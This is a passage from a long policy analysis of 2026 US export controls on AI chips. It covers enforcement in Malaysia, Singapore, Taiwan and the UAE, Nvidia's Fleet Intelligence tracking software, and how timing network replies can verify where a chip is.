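BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy these chips in any country, and a rented chip does the same calculations as a purchased one. BIS argues that access to large amounts of computing could help Chinese companies train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. In a November press release, BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on physical shipments.

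The argument is sound as far as the computing goes. But for the United States, renting chips has one advantage over selling them, because an operator can cut off a tenant at any time, while nobody can recall a chip from Shenzhen. If the rule drives some Chinese customers from rented chips to smuggled ones, the United States loses that control. How often this happens will depend on how well the authorities deal with smuggling.

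Lawyers have mostly criticised the rule's legal basis. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The new rule avoids directly contradicting this advice by regulating the hardware. It controls the sale of a chip to a data centre with certain tenants and treats a later change of tenants as a transfer of the chip.

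This works reasonably well for new deliveries, because American export law has long restricted goods according to their end use. It works less well for the 90-day deadline, since a data centre that keeps its existing tenants neither exports a chip nor changes its use. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition such an operator would be breaking. The only penalty the rule mentions is "future export restrictions", so the practical threat is that BIS will block the operator's next delivery.

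BIS's account of its 2023 restriction has annoyed lawyers more. BIS now says that the restriction on chips "for" Chinese companies "has never been limited" to cases where the company receives them. It says the restriction always applied to sites where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it asks companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past data-centre projects "contestable", and the *Toaster* article mocks the idea that a ban had existed all along without anyone noticing. As recently as May 2026, BIS had issued guidance assuring genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop ongoing activities that otherwise complied with the regulations.

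BIS's interpretation is a possible reading of "for an entity", but a poor basis for punishing companies that relied on the agency's published advice. An operator that relied on that advice may reduce any penalty by reporting itself, but doing so concedes the point its lawyers would want to dispute. A company would find it hard to challenge the rule in advance, because Congress has exempted most BIS decisions under the export control law from ordinary court review.

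BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have settled the question of its powers. The bill would let the agency control foreigners' access to restricted items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. WilmerHale reads BIS's support as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law.

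The bill had not become law by 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. BIS would then have to defend its February deadline under existing law.

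## Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the UAE: what countries on the route can do

The November 2026 rule reaches foreign data centres mainly through their suppliers. BIS can block the next delivery, but it cannot search a building in Johor, open a company's bank records in Singapore or stop a container in a Taiwanese port. Local authorities can do these things under their own laws, and they decide how much to tell Washington.

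| | Main instrument | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permit rule for AI chips leaving or crossing the country, and a planned disclosure law | The permit rule's legal text covers only suspected weapons use |
| Singapore | Fraud and money-laundering charges | Most chips billed to Singapore never arrive there |
| Taiwan | Customs seizures, and forgery and breach-of-trust charges | Exporters can declare a harmless destination |
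| UAE | A list of approved recipients agreed with Washington | The published rule sets no chip count or inspection schedule |

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips needed a permit, "effective immediately" (SpaceDaily, *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips*, 2025). At the time, Malaysia faced a 25 per cent tariff on its exports to the United States. The Trump administration's tariff letters had warned countries about goods rerouted through their territory (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*).

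The legal text is much narrower than the announcement. It is a directive under a section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. An exporter must notify the ministry 30 days ahead if it knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may support weapons of mass destruction, and the ministry then decides whether to require a permit. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that an exporter with no such suspicion need not give notice, although the law firm was unsure whether the ministry would insist on it anyway. On that reading, a broker would not have to tell the ministry before sending H200s to a Shanghai company that trains chatbots.

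The directive is strict where it applies. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the directive's performance thresholds largely copy the American ones, and that an applicant must attach a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. Malaysia would therefore refuse a permit for American chips that BIS had not licensed. An individual who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of RM10 million (about $2.4 million), and a company faces a fine of up to RM20 million.

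Malaysia could close the gap by adding the chips to its control list, because every export would then need a permit, whatever its purpose. The ministry said in July 2025 that it was considering this. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. He said the government was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against such re-exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The review suggests that the 2025 rule does not cover every shipment.

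### Chip imports and electricity meters

Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are running. Johari's main proposal is a law that would make data centres disclose their locations, the companies behind them, how many graphics processors they import and how much electricity they use. The duty would apply only to chips under US export control, and the government expects to bring its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

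The Malaysian government currently knows little about who uses the chips. *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, in The Straits Times, reports that importing them requires no licence and that data centres need not reveal their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The Korea Times puts the Chinese share in Johor at 65 per cent. Half of 1.4 gigawatts is roughly 700 times the power drawn by the largest H100 cluster that a data centre can give Chinese tenants without triggering the US rule. But much of that capacity may run ordinary cloud services without AI chips.

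Electricity readings can't give an exact chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that chips often draw less than their rated power, and that cooling and other equipment add an unknown amount. At Nvidia's power ratings for eight-chip servers, 10 megawatts could run about 7,800 H100s or 5,600 B200s. The readings are more useful for exposing implausible claims. If an operator declares 20,000 B200s at a site, which would need about 36 megawatts, and the site never draws more than 10, most of the chips must be idle, switched off or somewhere else. An inspector would still have to visit to find out whether the chips are there.

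Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use. The charge is meant to free up the grid, but it would also make it more expensive to keep an empty data centre as cover for smuggling.

Import declarations could be compared with American records. BIS should have a figure for each delivery to Malaysia, from either a licence or a supplier's monthly report. If the Malaysian total were lower, some chips would have gone missing before they reached the data centre. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers. Without them, the comparison would show how many chips were missing but not which ones. He said that American authorities "can always check with the government".

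Operators may struggle to supply the information. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star newspaper that most of them have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some provide only space and power for tenants' own servers and have little idea who uses those servers. Tan recommended a confidential reporting channel so that the authorities could identify the relevant sites without exposing commercial secrets.

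Malaysia's treatment of Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, shows how quickly American decisions can affect a host country that has little law of its own to apply. On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate the company. He could not see which law would apply if it had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking customs records for re-exports. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List later that month, the ministry had Malaysia's investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven, although no Malaysian court or agency had announced a finding against them.

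### Singapore prosecutes the lie

The minister Tan See Leng told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. Its own export-control act follows multilateral agreements. Prosecutors have instead charged people with fraud for allegedly lying to the server makers about who would use the machines.

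The police charged three men that February, acting on an anonymous tip. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* sets out the allegations. Two of the men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, worked for a group of companies called Aperia. Prosecutors charged Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, in 2026. Wei, Woon and Lim allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The third man, Li Ming, allegedly claimed that he worked for a company called Luxuriate Your Life and that it would keep its servers and lease them out.

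Singapore's fraud charges do not require prosecutors to prove a breach of American law or to trace the servers to China. This helps prosecutors considerably, because the authorities know that the servers went on to Malaysia but have not established whether they stayed there. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, acknowledged this uncertainty in 2025, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*.

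In November 2026 prosecutors extended the case to buyers further down the chain. They brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies, for allegedly consenting to money laundering by those companies (CNA, *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*, 2026). The companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than US$100 million. The police allege that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's false statements. In total, five people and six companies have been charged, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*.

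This treats servers obtained through a lie much like stolen goods. If the courts accept this approach, a reseller that had good reason to suspect the original sale could be guilty without having spoken to the manufacturer. The average price, about $109,000 a server, is well under half what Greg Lui allegedly paid for each of his H100 servers, so some of the 917 probably held weaker AI chips or none. The authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

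No court has yet ruled on the charges, and Shi's next hearing is on 4 January 2027. He faces up to ten years in prison on each charge. The police have also blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (US$43 million) in connection with the case. The owners of a shell company are less likely to ignore the loss of a house than an American civil penalty against the company.

Singapore can prosecute buyers who lie to a manufacturer about who will use its servers. If the manufacturer never asks, the buyer has no reason to lie, and Singapore has much less to prosecute. American know-your-customer duties therefore help Singapore's police, even though Singapore does not enforce them.

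Inspections in Singapore can cover only a small share of the chip trade. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in figures from 2025, but that only 1 per cent of the chips were used there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the rest went straight to other countries. The government says it knows exactly where the chips in Singapore's own data centres are and can arrange for American officials to check them. In other sales, the company and its bank account may be in Singapore while the servers are in Malaysia.

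### Missing records and missing requests

When servers pass through several countries, each country holds part of the evidence, as Singapore's police found in the Megaspeed inquiry. The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore had told its American counterparts that Super Micro was giving it little help, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little in response to repeated requests. Teo acknowledged that law-enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information.

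On 13 November 2026, 21 months after Singapore opened its inquiry, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his country had received no formal request on the matter from either Singapore or the United States. Officials may have spoken informally, and Malaysia's ministry says the three countries are working closely together. But by then Singapore's police had closed their case against Alice Huang for lack of evidence, and Malaysian customs records might have helped them.

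### Taiwan charges insiders

Press reports on Taiwan's main case give different figures for the servers (74 or 130) and the defendants (eight or nine), but they all describe one indictment, which prosecutors in the port city of Keelung brought on 24 August 2026. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group allegedly produced false papers stating that 130 servers would stay in Taiwan. Seventy-four left the country and reached their buyers through China, Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56, which the exporters had declared for Japan. *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) lists eight defendants because the ninth faces separate charges over money allegedly taken from a distributor.

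GZERO Media values the 74 servers at roughly $40 million. At eight chips each, they would hold 592 B300s, with the computing power of about 2,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times what a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence under the November rule.

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export strategic high-technology goods, but the eight defendants are charged with breach of trust and forgery, which are general criminal offences. Breach of trust usually means betraying an employer or client, so it suits a case whose defendants include an Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro. As in Singapore, prosecutors are relying on duties people owe to private companies. That approach would be much weaker if the company's management had approved the sale.

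Other countries can learn the most from the customs seizure. Shipping B300s to Japan is usually legal under American rules, so an officer who checked only the declared destination would have had no reason to stop them. Taiwan could compare the export declaration with the buyer's promise to keep the servers in Taiwan. BIS could not have made that comparison in time unless Taiwan or the manufacturer had sent it both documents.

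### The UAE's approved list

The United Arab Emirates negotiated its position with Washington. The two governments signed a technology agreement in May 2025, and in July 2026 BIS moved the country into a more favoured group for export licensing. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts three kinds of recipient:

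- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies or contractors
- eight American companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries
- the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, about half the average time BIS took on a licence application in 2025. BIS assesses each applicant's compliance record. By April, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply as other companies do. Becoming American would presumably make them easier for US courts and investigators to reach.

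Approved companies are still subject to controls based on end use, including the November rule's limit on Chinese tenants. G42 can therefore receive chips without a licence, but its suppliers need one if it rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies.

In return, the United States relies on the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion and its system for controlling sensitive goods. BIS also stations an export control officer there. The July rule does not require the UAE to report how many chips it holds or to accept a set number of inspections. The governments may have privately agreed to stricter terms, but outsiders cannot judge any such terms.

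The published reasons for the UAE's promotion go well beyond chip security and include its help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. It is the only country in its new group that does not belong to the multilateral export-control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. The approved list is a workable way to limit who receives chips, but the UAE's place in that group is weak evidence that its checks are better than Singapore's.

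### The view from the countries on the list

BIS says the five countries on its new licence list, including Malaysia and Singapore, present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Wong responded to the November rule by restating Singapore's legal position that it does not enforce American controls but will act against businesses that use the country to evade them. Malaysia's trade ministry reminded operators that the rule was already in force, but by 24 November it had not issued a formal notice because it was still asking Washington for clarification.

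Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The department can add more countries to the licence list too. These threats give trading economies a strong reason to cooperate, but they make it harder for ministers to present their own chip laws as a national choice.

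Local companies object most to the exemption for American ones. A Singaporean data centre needs a licence for chips that Amazon or Google can install in Singapore without one. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a "two-tier operating environment". The exemption makes sense for enforcement, since US courts can reach an American parent company's assets and executives, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

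The costs have been largest in Malaysia, where data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost about RM5.5 billion in market value in the week that the Megaspeed allegations became widely known. Financing deals also slowed. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. That halt goes further than the licence requirement.

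US chip curbs may hurt Malaysia's data-centre builders less than some of its operators. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026), analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to remain strong but shift towards American customers, who already account for most of the builders' work. The curbs would then mainly hurt local operators that had filled their data centres with Chinese tenants.

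Malaysia has reasons to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. Ewan Lusty, of the advisory firm Flint Global, predicted in Dialogue Earth's *Can Malaysia’s AI data centres go green?* that Malaysia would avoid "definitive action" that antagonised either power. A disclosure law that covers only chips under US controls fits that prediction. It would also give a small advantage to suppliers of other chips, because their customers would have nothing to declare.

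### Whether better assurance brings more sales

American officials present tighter checks as a way to sell more chips safely. In May 2025, when the government dropped the worldwide licensing rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler promised a new policy of sharing AI technology with "trusted foreign countries", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The November rule follows the same logic by making a host country's own enforcement a factor in licence decisions.

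The UAE partly supports the argument, since it accepted a list of approved recipients and those recipients now get chips without a licence. Singapore is harder to reconcile with it. Singapore had prosecuted alleged fraudsters, let BIS inspect Megaspeed and tracked the chips in its own data centres, but the United States still put it on the higher-risk list. That decision is defensible because companies registered in Singapore handled many of the suspicious sales, even though the chips went elsewhere. But a licence requirement for chips entering Singapore does little about chips that never arrive there. The licence requirement for Malaysia covers more of that trade.

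An approved list like the UAE's would suit Singapore better. The government already knows which data centres hold the chips, so it could name them, open them to American inspectors and report the numbers. Teo and Kessler spoke on 17 November and agreed to work on "practical arrangements" for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. It would be harder for Malaysia to offer such a list before its disclosure law passes, because the ministry does not yet know who the Chinese customers of the country's data centres are.

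## Nvidia's location check: measuring where a chip is

A government that wants to know which chips are in its data centres has to send inspectors or trust the operators' figures. Nvidia can collect this information through Fleet Intelligence, software that runs on the servers and reports on the chips inside them. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as an optional maintenance tool. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that some cloud companies abroad would have to use the software so that they could show American officials where their chips were.

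### From maintenance tool to condition of supply

Nvidia first described a service that customers could choose to install. It would track power use, temperature and errors across thousands of chips, and could read a machine's settings but not change them. At about the same time, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story in The Standard, reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia expected to offer this first on its Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older ones, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

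Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in May 2026. By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners also had to enrol.

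Nvidia's 30 November announcement extends the requirement to "non-US Neocloud providers". A neocloud is a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips, unlike a general provider such as Amazon. The sentence setting the requirement does not define the term, so the requirement could exclude a Malaysian telephone company that rents out chips as a sideline. It is also unclear whether the requirement covers an American neocloud's site in Johor. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* describes the group as neoclouds "outside the US", which might include such a site.

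Nvidia has not said when or how it will check locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not disclosed a penalty for refusing either. Withholding the next delivery would be the obvious penalty, and some customers may adopt the software willingly. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, who called the new American export rules "another hurdle" and said his company would gladly adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

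Of the buyers in the earlier cases, Megaspeed fits the requirement best. Hao Global was a US company, based in Texas, and did not run a cloud. Flying Tiger, which ordered the 130 servers in Taiwan, was a trading firm. Smugglers could therefore avoid the software by buying through a company that does not claim to be a neocloud, unless Nvidia or its distributors extend the requirement to other customers.

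Coverage is also small so far. Nvidia says the check covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported.

### What the software reports, and to whom

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with Nvidia's service. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide lists how often the agent sends each kind of data unless the operator changes the settings.

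| Information | Default frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Health data, such as power, temperature, workload and errors | Every minute | Readings from the server and its chips |
| Inventory of the hardware | Every hour | The agent |
| Evidence of the chip's identity and the state of its built-in software | Every 24 hours | The chip, which signs it |
| Site, called a "compute zone" | When the operator sets it | The operator |

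The last row matters most for export control. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* defines a compute zone as a group of machines in a similar location, such as a data centre or a country. A new machine is "Unassigned" until the operator puts it in a zone, so a dishonest operator could put a server in Shanghai into a zone called Johor.

Timing could expose that lie, but Nvidia's documents don't make clear whether the released software uses it. The company's technical description from May 2026 explains in detail how the chip signs evidence of its identity but does not mention a location check based on delay. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, lists network delay among the readings the software collects and states that the chip's certificate signs the whole package. In Nvidia's own account, the signature covers only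 the identity evidence. If BIS is to rely on Fleet Intelligence in audits, it needs to settle this first.

All this information goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, which keeps it for 365 days by default. The operator can view it on a dashboard and download the inventory as a spreadsheet. According to Nvidia's announcement, customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them. Nvidia does not describe any automatic feed to BIS, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

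The operator can reduce the health reports from one a minute to one a day, and can turn off the inventory and the identity check. Nvidia's *Usage* guide describes a command that withdraws a machine from the service, after which the machine sends nothing until someone enrols it again. The agent's source code is public, and Nvidia (2026) lets it send data to other compatible systems. These features make sense in a maintenance tool because they reassure customers about what data leaves their buildings, but they weaken a compliance tool unless Nvidia forbids customers from using them or treats a withdrawn machine as a red flag.

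### How a chip proves its identity

A location is useful only if the verifier knows which chip it belongs to, and attestation can identify the chip. Nvidia vouches for the secret key in each of its newer chips with a digital certificate. Anyone with the certificate can check the chip's signature without learning the key.

In Fleet Intelligence, the agent obtains measurements of the chip's built-in software, and the chip signs them. The agent sends them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The agent also stores the address of a server that issues a "nonce", a number used only once, to guard against replayed answers.

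A pass is strong evidence that a real Nvidia chip with that identity was switched on and able to respond. But it does not show where the chip was, so a smuggled chip in Shenzhen would pass as easily as a legal one in Johor.

Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell chips and the Vera Rubin generation that succeeds them. H100s and H200s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, can send health readings and an inventory through this service, but not signed evidence. H100s and H200s made up most of the hardware in the Texas case, and they are also the chips the United States licensed for China. The gap will shrink as operators replace old chips, but smuggled Hoppers will be useful for years.

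### Timing the reply

A signed reply can also show how far away the chip might be, because no signal travels faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an undated proposal informed by interviews with seven professors, describes how to build a system on this principle. It calls the servers that do the timing "landmarks". Simplified, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The verifier rents landmarks in known places, close to where buyers legally install chips.
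2. The chip's owner adjusts its firewall so that the landmarks can exchange messages with the machine.
3. The chip proves its identity with its key and sets up an encrypted connection to a landmark.
4. The landmark sends a message over that connection, notes the time, and notes it again when the reply arrives.
5. It does this about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, which contains the least delay from network traffic.
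6. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier combines their results.

The message in the fourth step has to contain something unpredictable, so that nobody can send the reply before the message arrives. The landmark also does the timing itself, because the owner might change the chip's clock.

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in the glass of an optical fibre. A signal that makes a round trip of *t* milliseconds has travelled at most 200·*t* km in fibre. Half of that was the outward journey, so the chip is no more than

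100·*t* km

from the landmark. Radio signals through the air travel at nearly the vacuum speed. A verifier who wants to allow for them uses 150·*t* km instead.

This formula counts computing time as travel time, so if a chip needed five milliseconds to produce a signature, the limit would grow by 500 km. This is a good reason to verify the chip's identity first and then time only short messages, as the proposal does.

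Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor does it for them. If that processor could copy the AI chip's key, or use it from a distance, the landmark would be timing the wrong machine. Under the proposal, the processor would therefore only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed. Newer designs that put both in one unit make this safer, because the two cannot be far apart.

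### A chip declared to be in Johor

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in a data centre in Johor, about 50 km from a landmark in Singapore. A message would take half a millisecond to travel there and back through a straight fibre. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the fastest of 20 replies might take two milliseconds.

A chip that answers in two milliseconds is within 200 km of the landmark in Singapore if the signal travelled in fibre, or within 300 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer through fibre, or at least 17 at the vacuum speed.

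| Fastest round trip to Singapore | Limit in fibre | Limit at vacuum speed | Could the chip be in mainland China or Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only in the south, and only over a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

The two-millisecond reply does not prove that the chip is in Johor, because the 200 km circle around Singapore also contains Singapore itself and the Indonesian island of Batam. Moving a chip from Johor to Batam is a re-export, which may require a licence, but the Singapore landmark might not detect the move. To tell Johor from Singapore, the verifier needs a landmark inside Johor. If that landmark stood 60 km north of the border and received a reply within 0.3 milliseconds, the chip would be within 45 km of it, even if the signal travelled at the speed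 of light in a vacuum, and so outside Singapore.

A slow reply proves much less. A round trip to Shenzhen might take 30 milliseconds, but so could one to a chip in Johor with a congested or indirect connection. The verifier can conclude only that the chip might be in China. To show that it is there, the verifier needs a landmark close to the chip. If a landmark in Hong Kong received a reply in three milliseconds, the chip would almost certainly be in southern China.

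Landmarks therefore have to be close to the declared site. One in Frankfurt could not distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, because Shenzhen is closer to Frankfurt and any reply time that fits Johor also fits Shenzhen. Taiwan is more difficult because the strait separating it from the Chinese mainland is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest point. A landmark on the Taiwanese coast there would have to receive a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the opposite shore, or within 0.9 milliseconds to allow for signals faster than fibre. The proposal recommends especially dense coverage there and near the border between the two Koreas.

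### Why delay cannot bring a chip closer

The round trip is the sum of the travel time and every other delay. If *d* is the distance in kilometres and *w* is the total waiting time in milliseconds, then in fibre

*t* = *d*/100 + *w*,

and the limit that the verifier calculates is

100·*t* = *d* + 100·*w*.

Because *w* cannot be negative, the limit is always at least as large as the true distance, and anything the owner does to slow the reply raises it. Sending the traffic through another country makes the chip seem farther away, as do cables that do not run straight. A smuggler in Shenzhen who wants a chip to seem to be in Johor has to shorten the delay, but cannot shorten it below a physical minimum.

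El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares location checks for chips to Apple's Find My, which shows a lost phone on a map. Both locate a device, but an export check, unlike Find My, has to work against an owner who may not want the device found. This is why researchers prefer timing to methods in which the chip reports its own position.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) compares timing with two alternatives. Satellite positioning is accurate to 3–100 metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal, and data centres often block it. Positioning from nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers is accurate to 50–500 metres, but it relies on public networks that are easy to manipulate. Timing is accurate only to 10–1,000 km, but it is hard to fake, which matters more than precision for export control.

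In practice, the physical limit is often too loose to be useful, because real networks are much slower than light in a straight fibre. Under the proposal, the landmarks therefore time messages to one another over known distances. The verifier uses the results to draw a curve of the likely maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95 per cent of the observations fall within it. This gives a smaller area, but it is a statistical estimate rather than a guarantee, and someone with an unusually fast private connection could beat it. For this reason, IAPS considers the method vulnerable to moderately and highly capable adversaries. The proposal is more optimistic, on the grounds that such attacks are likely to be expensive and to leave other traces. Each view is probably right about some opponents, since a broker with a rented warehouse is unlikely to build a private international network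 but a state might.

A verifier can keep both numbers. The physical limit is the better basis for ruling out China, because it does not depend on how busy or well built the network is. The statistical estimate is useful for spotting a chip that has moved within the region.

### How accurate the method has been

The proposal cites research that located computers to within about 100 km. One team did this in Europe with 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 machines, and another achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. The European figure is a median, so up to half of the estimates had larger errors. An error of 100 km could place a chip in Johor Bahru on the wrong side of the border with Singapore, but it matters much less for a chip in Kuala Lumpur.

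These results also come from two regions with dense, well-connected networks. The proposal warns that in places with less developed infrastructure, internet providers may route even domestic traffic through another country, which lengthens the delay. The added delay cannot hide a diversion, but it could leave many honest operators unable to show that their chips are where they should be. The proposal recommends testing the system in the countries where it would run before anyone relies on it.

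There is little evidence from AI chips themselves. IAPS illustrated its method with real timing data for Japan and China from the company WonderNetwork, but its report came out before Nvidia's demonstrations. Those were private, so outsiders have no error rates to examine. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the feature would locate a chip about as accurately as other internet-based services. Such services often identify the right country even when they get the city wrong, and knowing the country would be enough for most export checks.

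### Chips that do not answer

Timing can locate a chip only if the chip replies, and a smuggler will usually want to avoid that. Boxed servers have no power, so they cannot reply. Even an honest company can take about six months to install servers after delivery, so a lack of replies during that period is weak evidence of smuggling. Someone can take the chips to another country in that time.

Some legitimate sites have no outside connection, for example because the owner handles secret work. Fleet Intelligence has an offline mode for these sites that saves the agent's readings to a file. An auditor could examine the file later but could not use it to time a reply.

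Other machines stop reporting for ordinary reasons. A chip may be broken or waiting for repair, or a new firewall may block the messages. Nvidia's guide recommends withdrawing a machine from the service when its owner retires it, moves it to another system or has trouble with its login details. Officials would accuse many honest operators if they treated every chip that stopped reporting as smuggled, but if they ignored these chips, smugglers could avoid detection just by unplugging the network cable.

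Fleet Intelligence runs on the server, so a buyer can also remove it easily by erasing the server's disk or moving the chips to another machine. Building the check into the chip's firmware would make it harder to remove, and the proposal recommends protecting that firmware against tampering. But a chip that works without an internet connection could still be used in secret.

Someone who extracted a chip's key could have another machine answer for it from an approved site, so the check would receive a false answer rather than none. Storing the key in a part of the chip that is hard to open or read helps protect against this. Each chip also has its own key, so an attacker would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. A flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would be much more serious.

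The most useful output of a location system may be the list of chips that never responded. To compile it, the verifier needs to know which chips the operator received. Nvidia has this information for its direct sales, but distributors and resellers hold much of the rest, which is one argument for a chip registry.

Suppose an operator in Johor took delivery of 10,000 chips, of which 9,200 respond quickly from the right area and 800 do not respond. The operator says the 800 are spares or awaiting installation. If 500 of them have gone to China, an inspector who chose chips at random from all 10,000 would need to check about 59 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one missing. An inspector who chose only from the 800 would need to check about four, even though the timing system does not show which of them are missing.

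The location check could also have helped in the Super Micro case. The dummy servers could not have signed anything, so by December 2025 the buyer would have had to explain why there had been no signed responses for about seven months.

In Megaspeed's case, the software could have shown Nvidia which chips were running and where, which would have helped when the company's first inventory missed 50,000 of them. It would not have revealed who was renting the chips.

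### Comparing timing with inspections

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, compares five families of methods for checking a chip's location. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise summarised the findings in his interview with Tavenner.

| Family | What it involves | Result |
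|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site and examines the chips | Met all four criteria |
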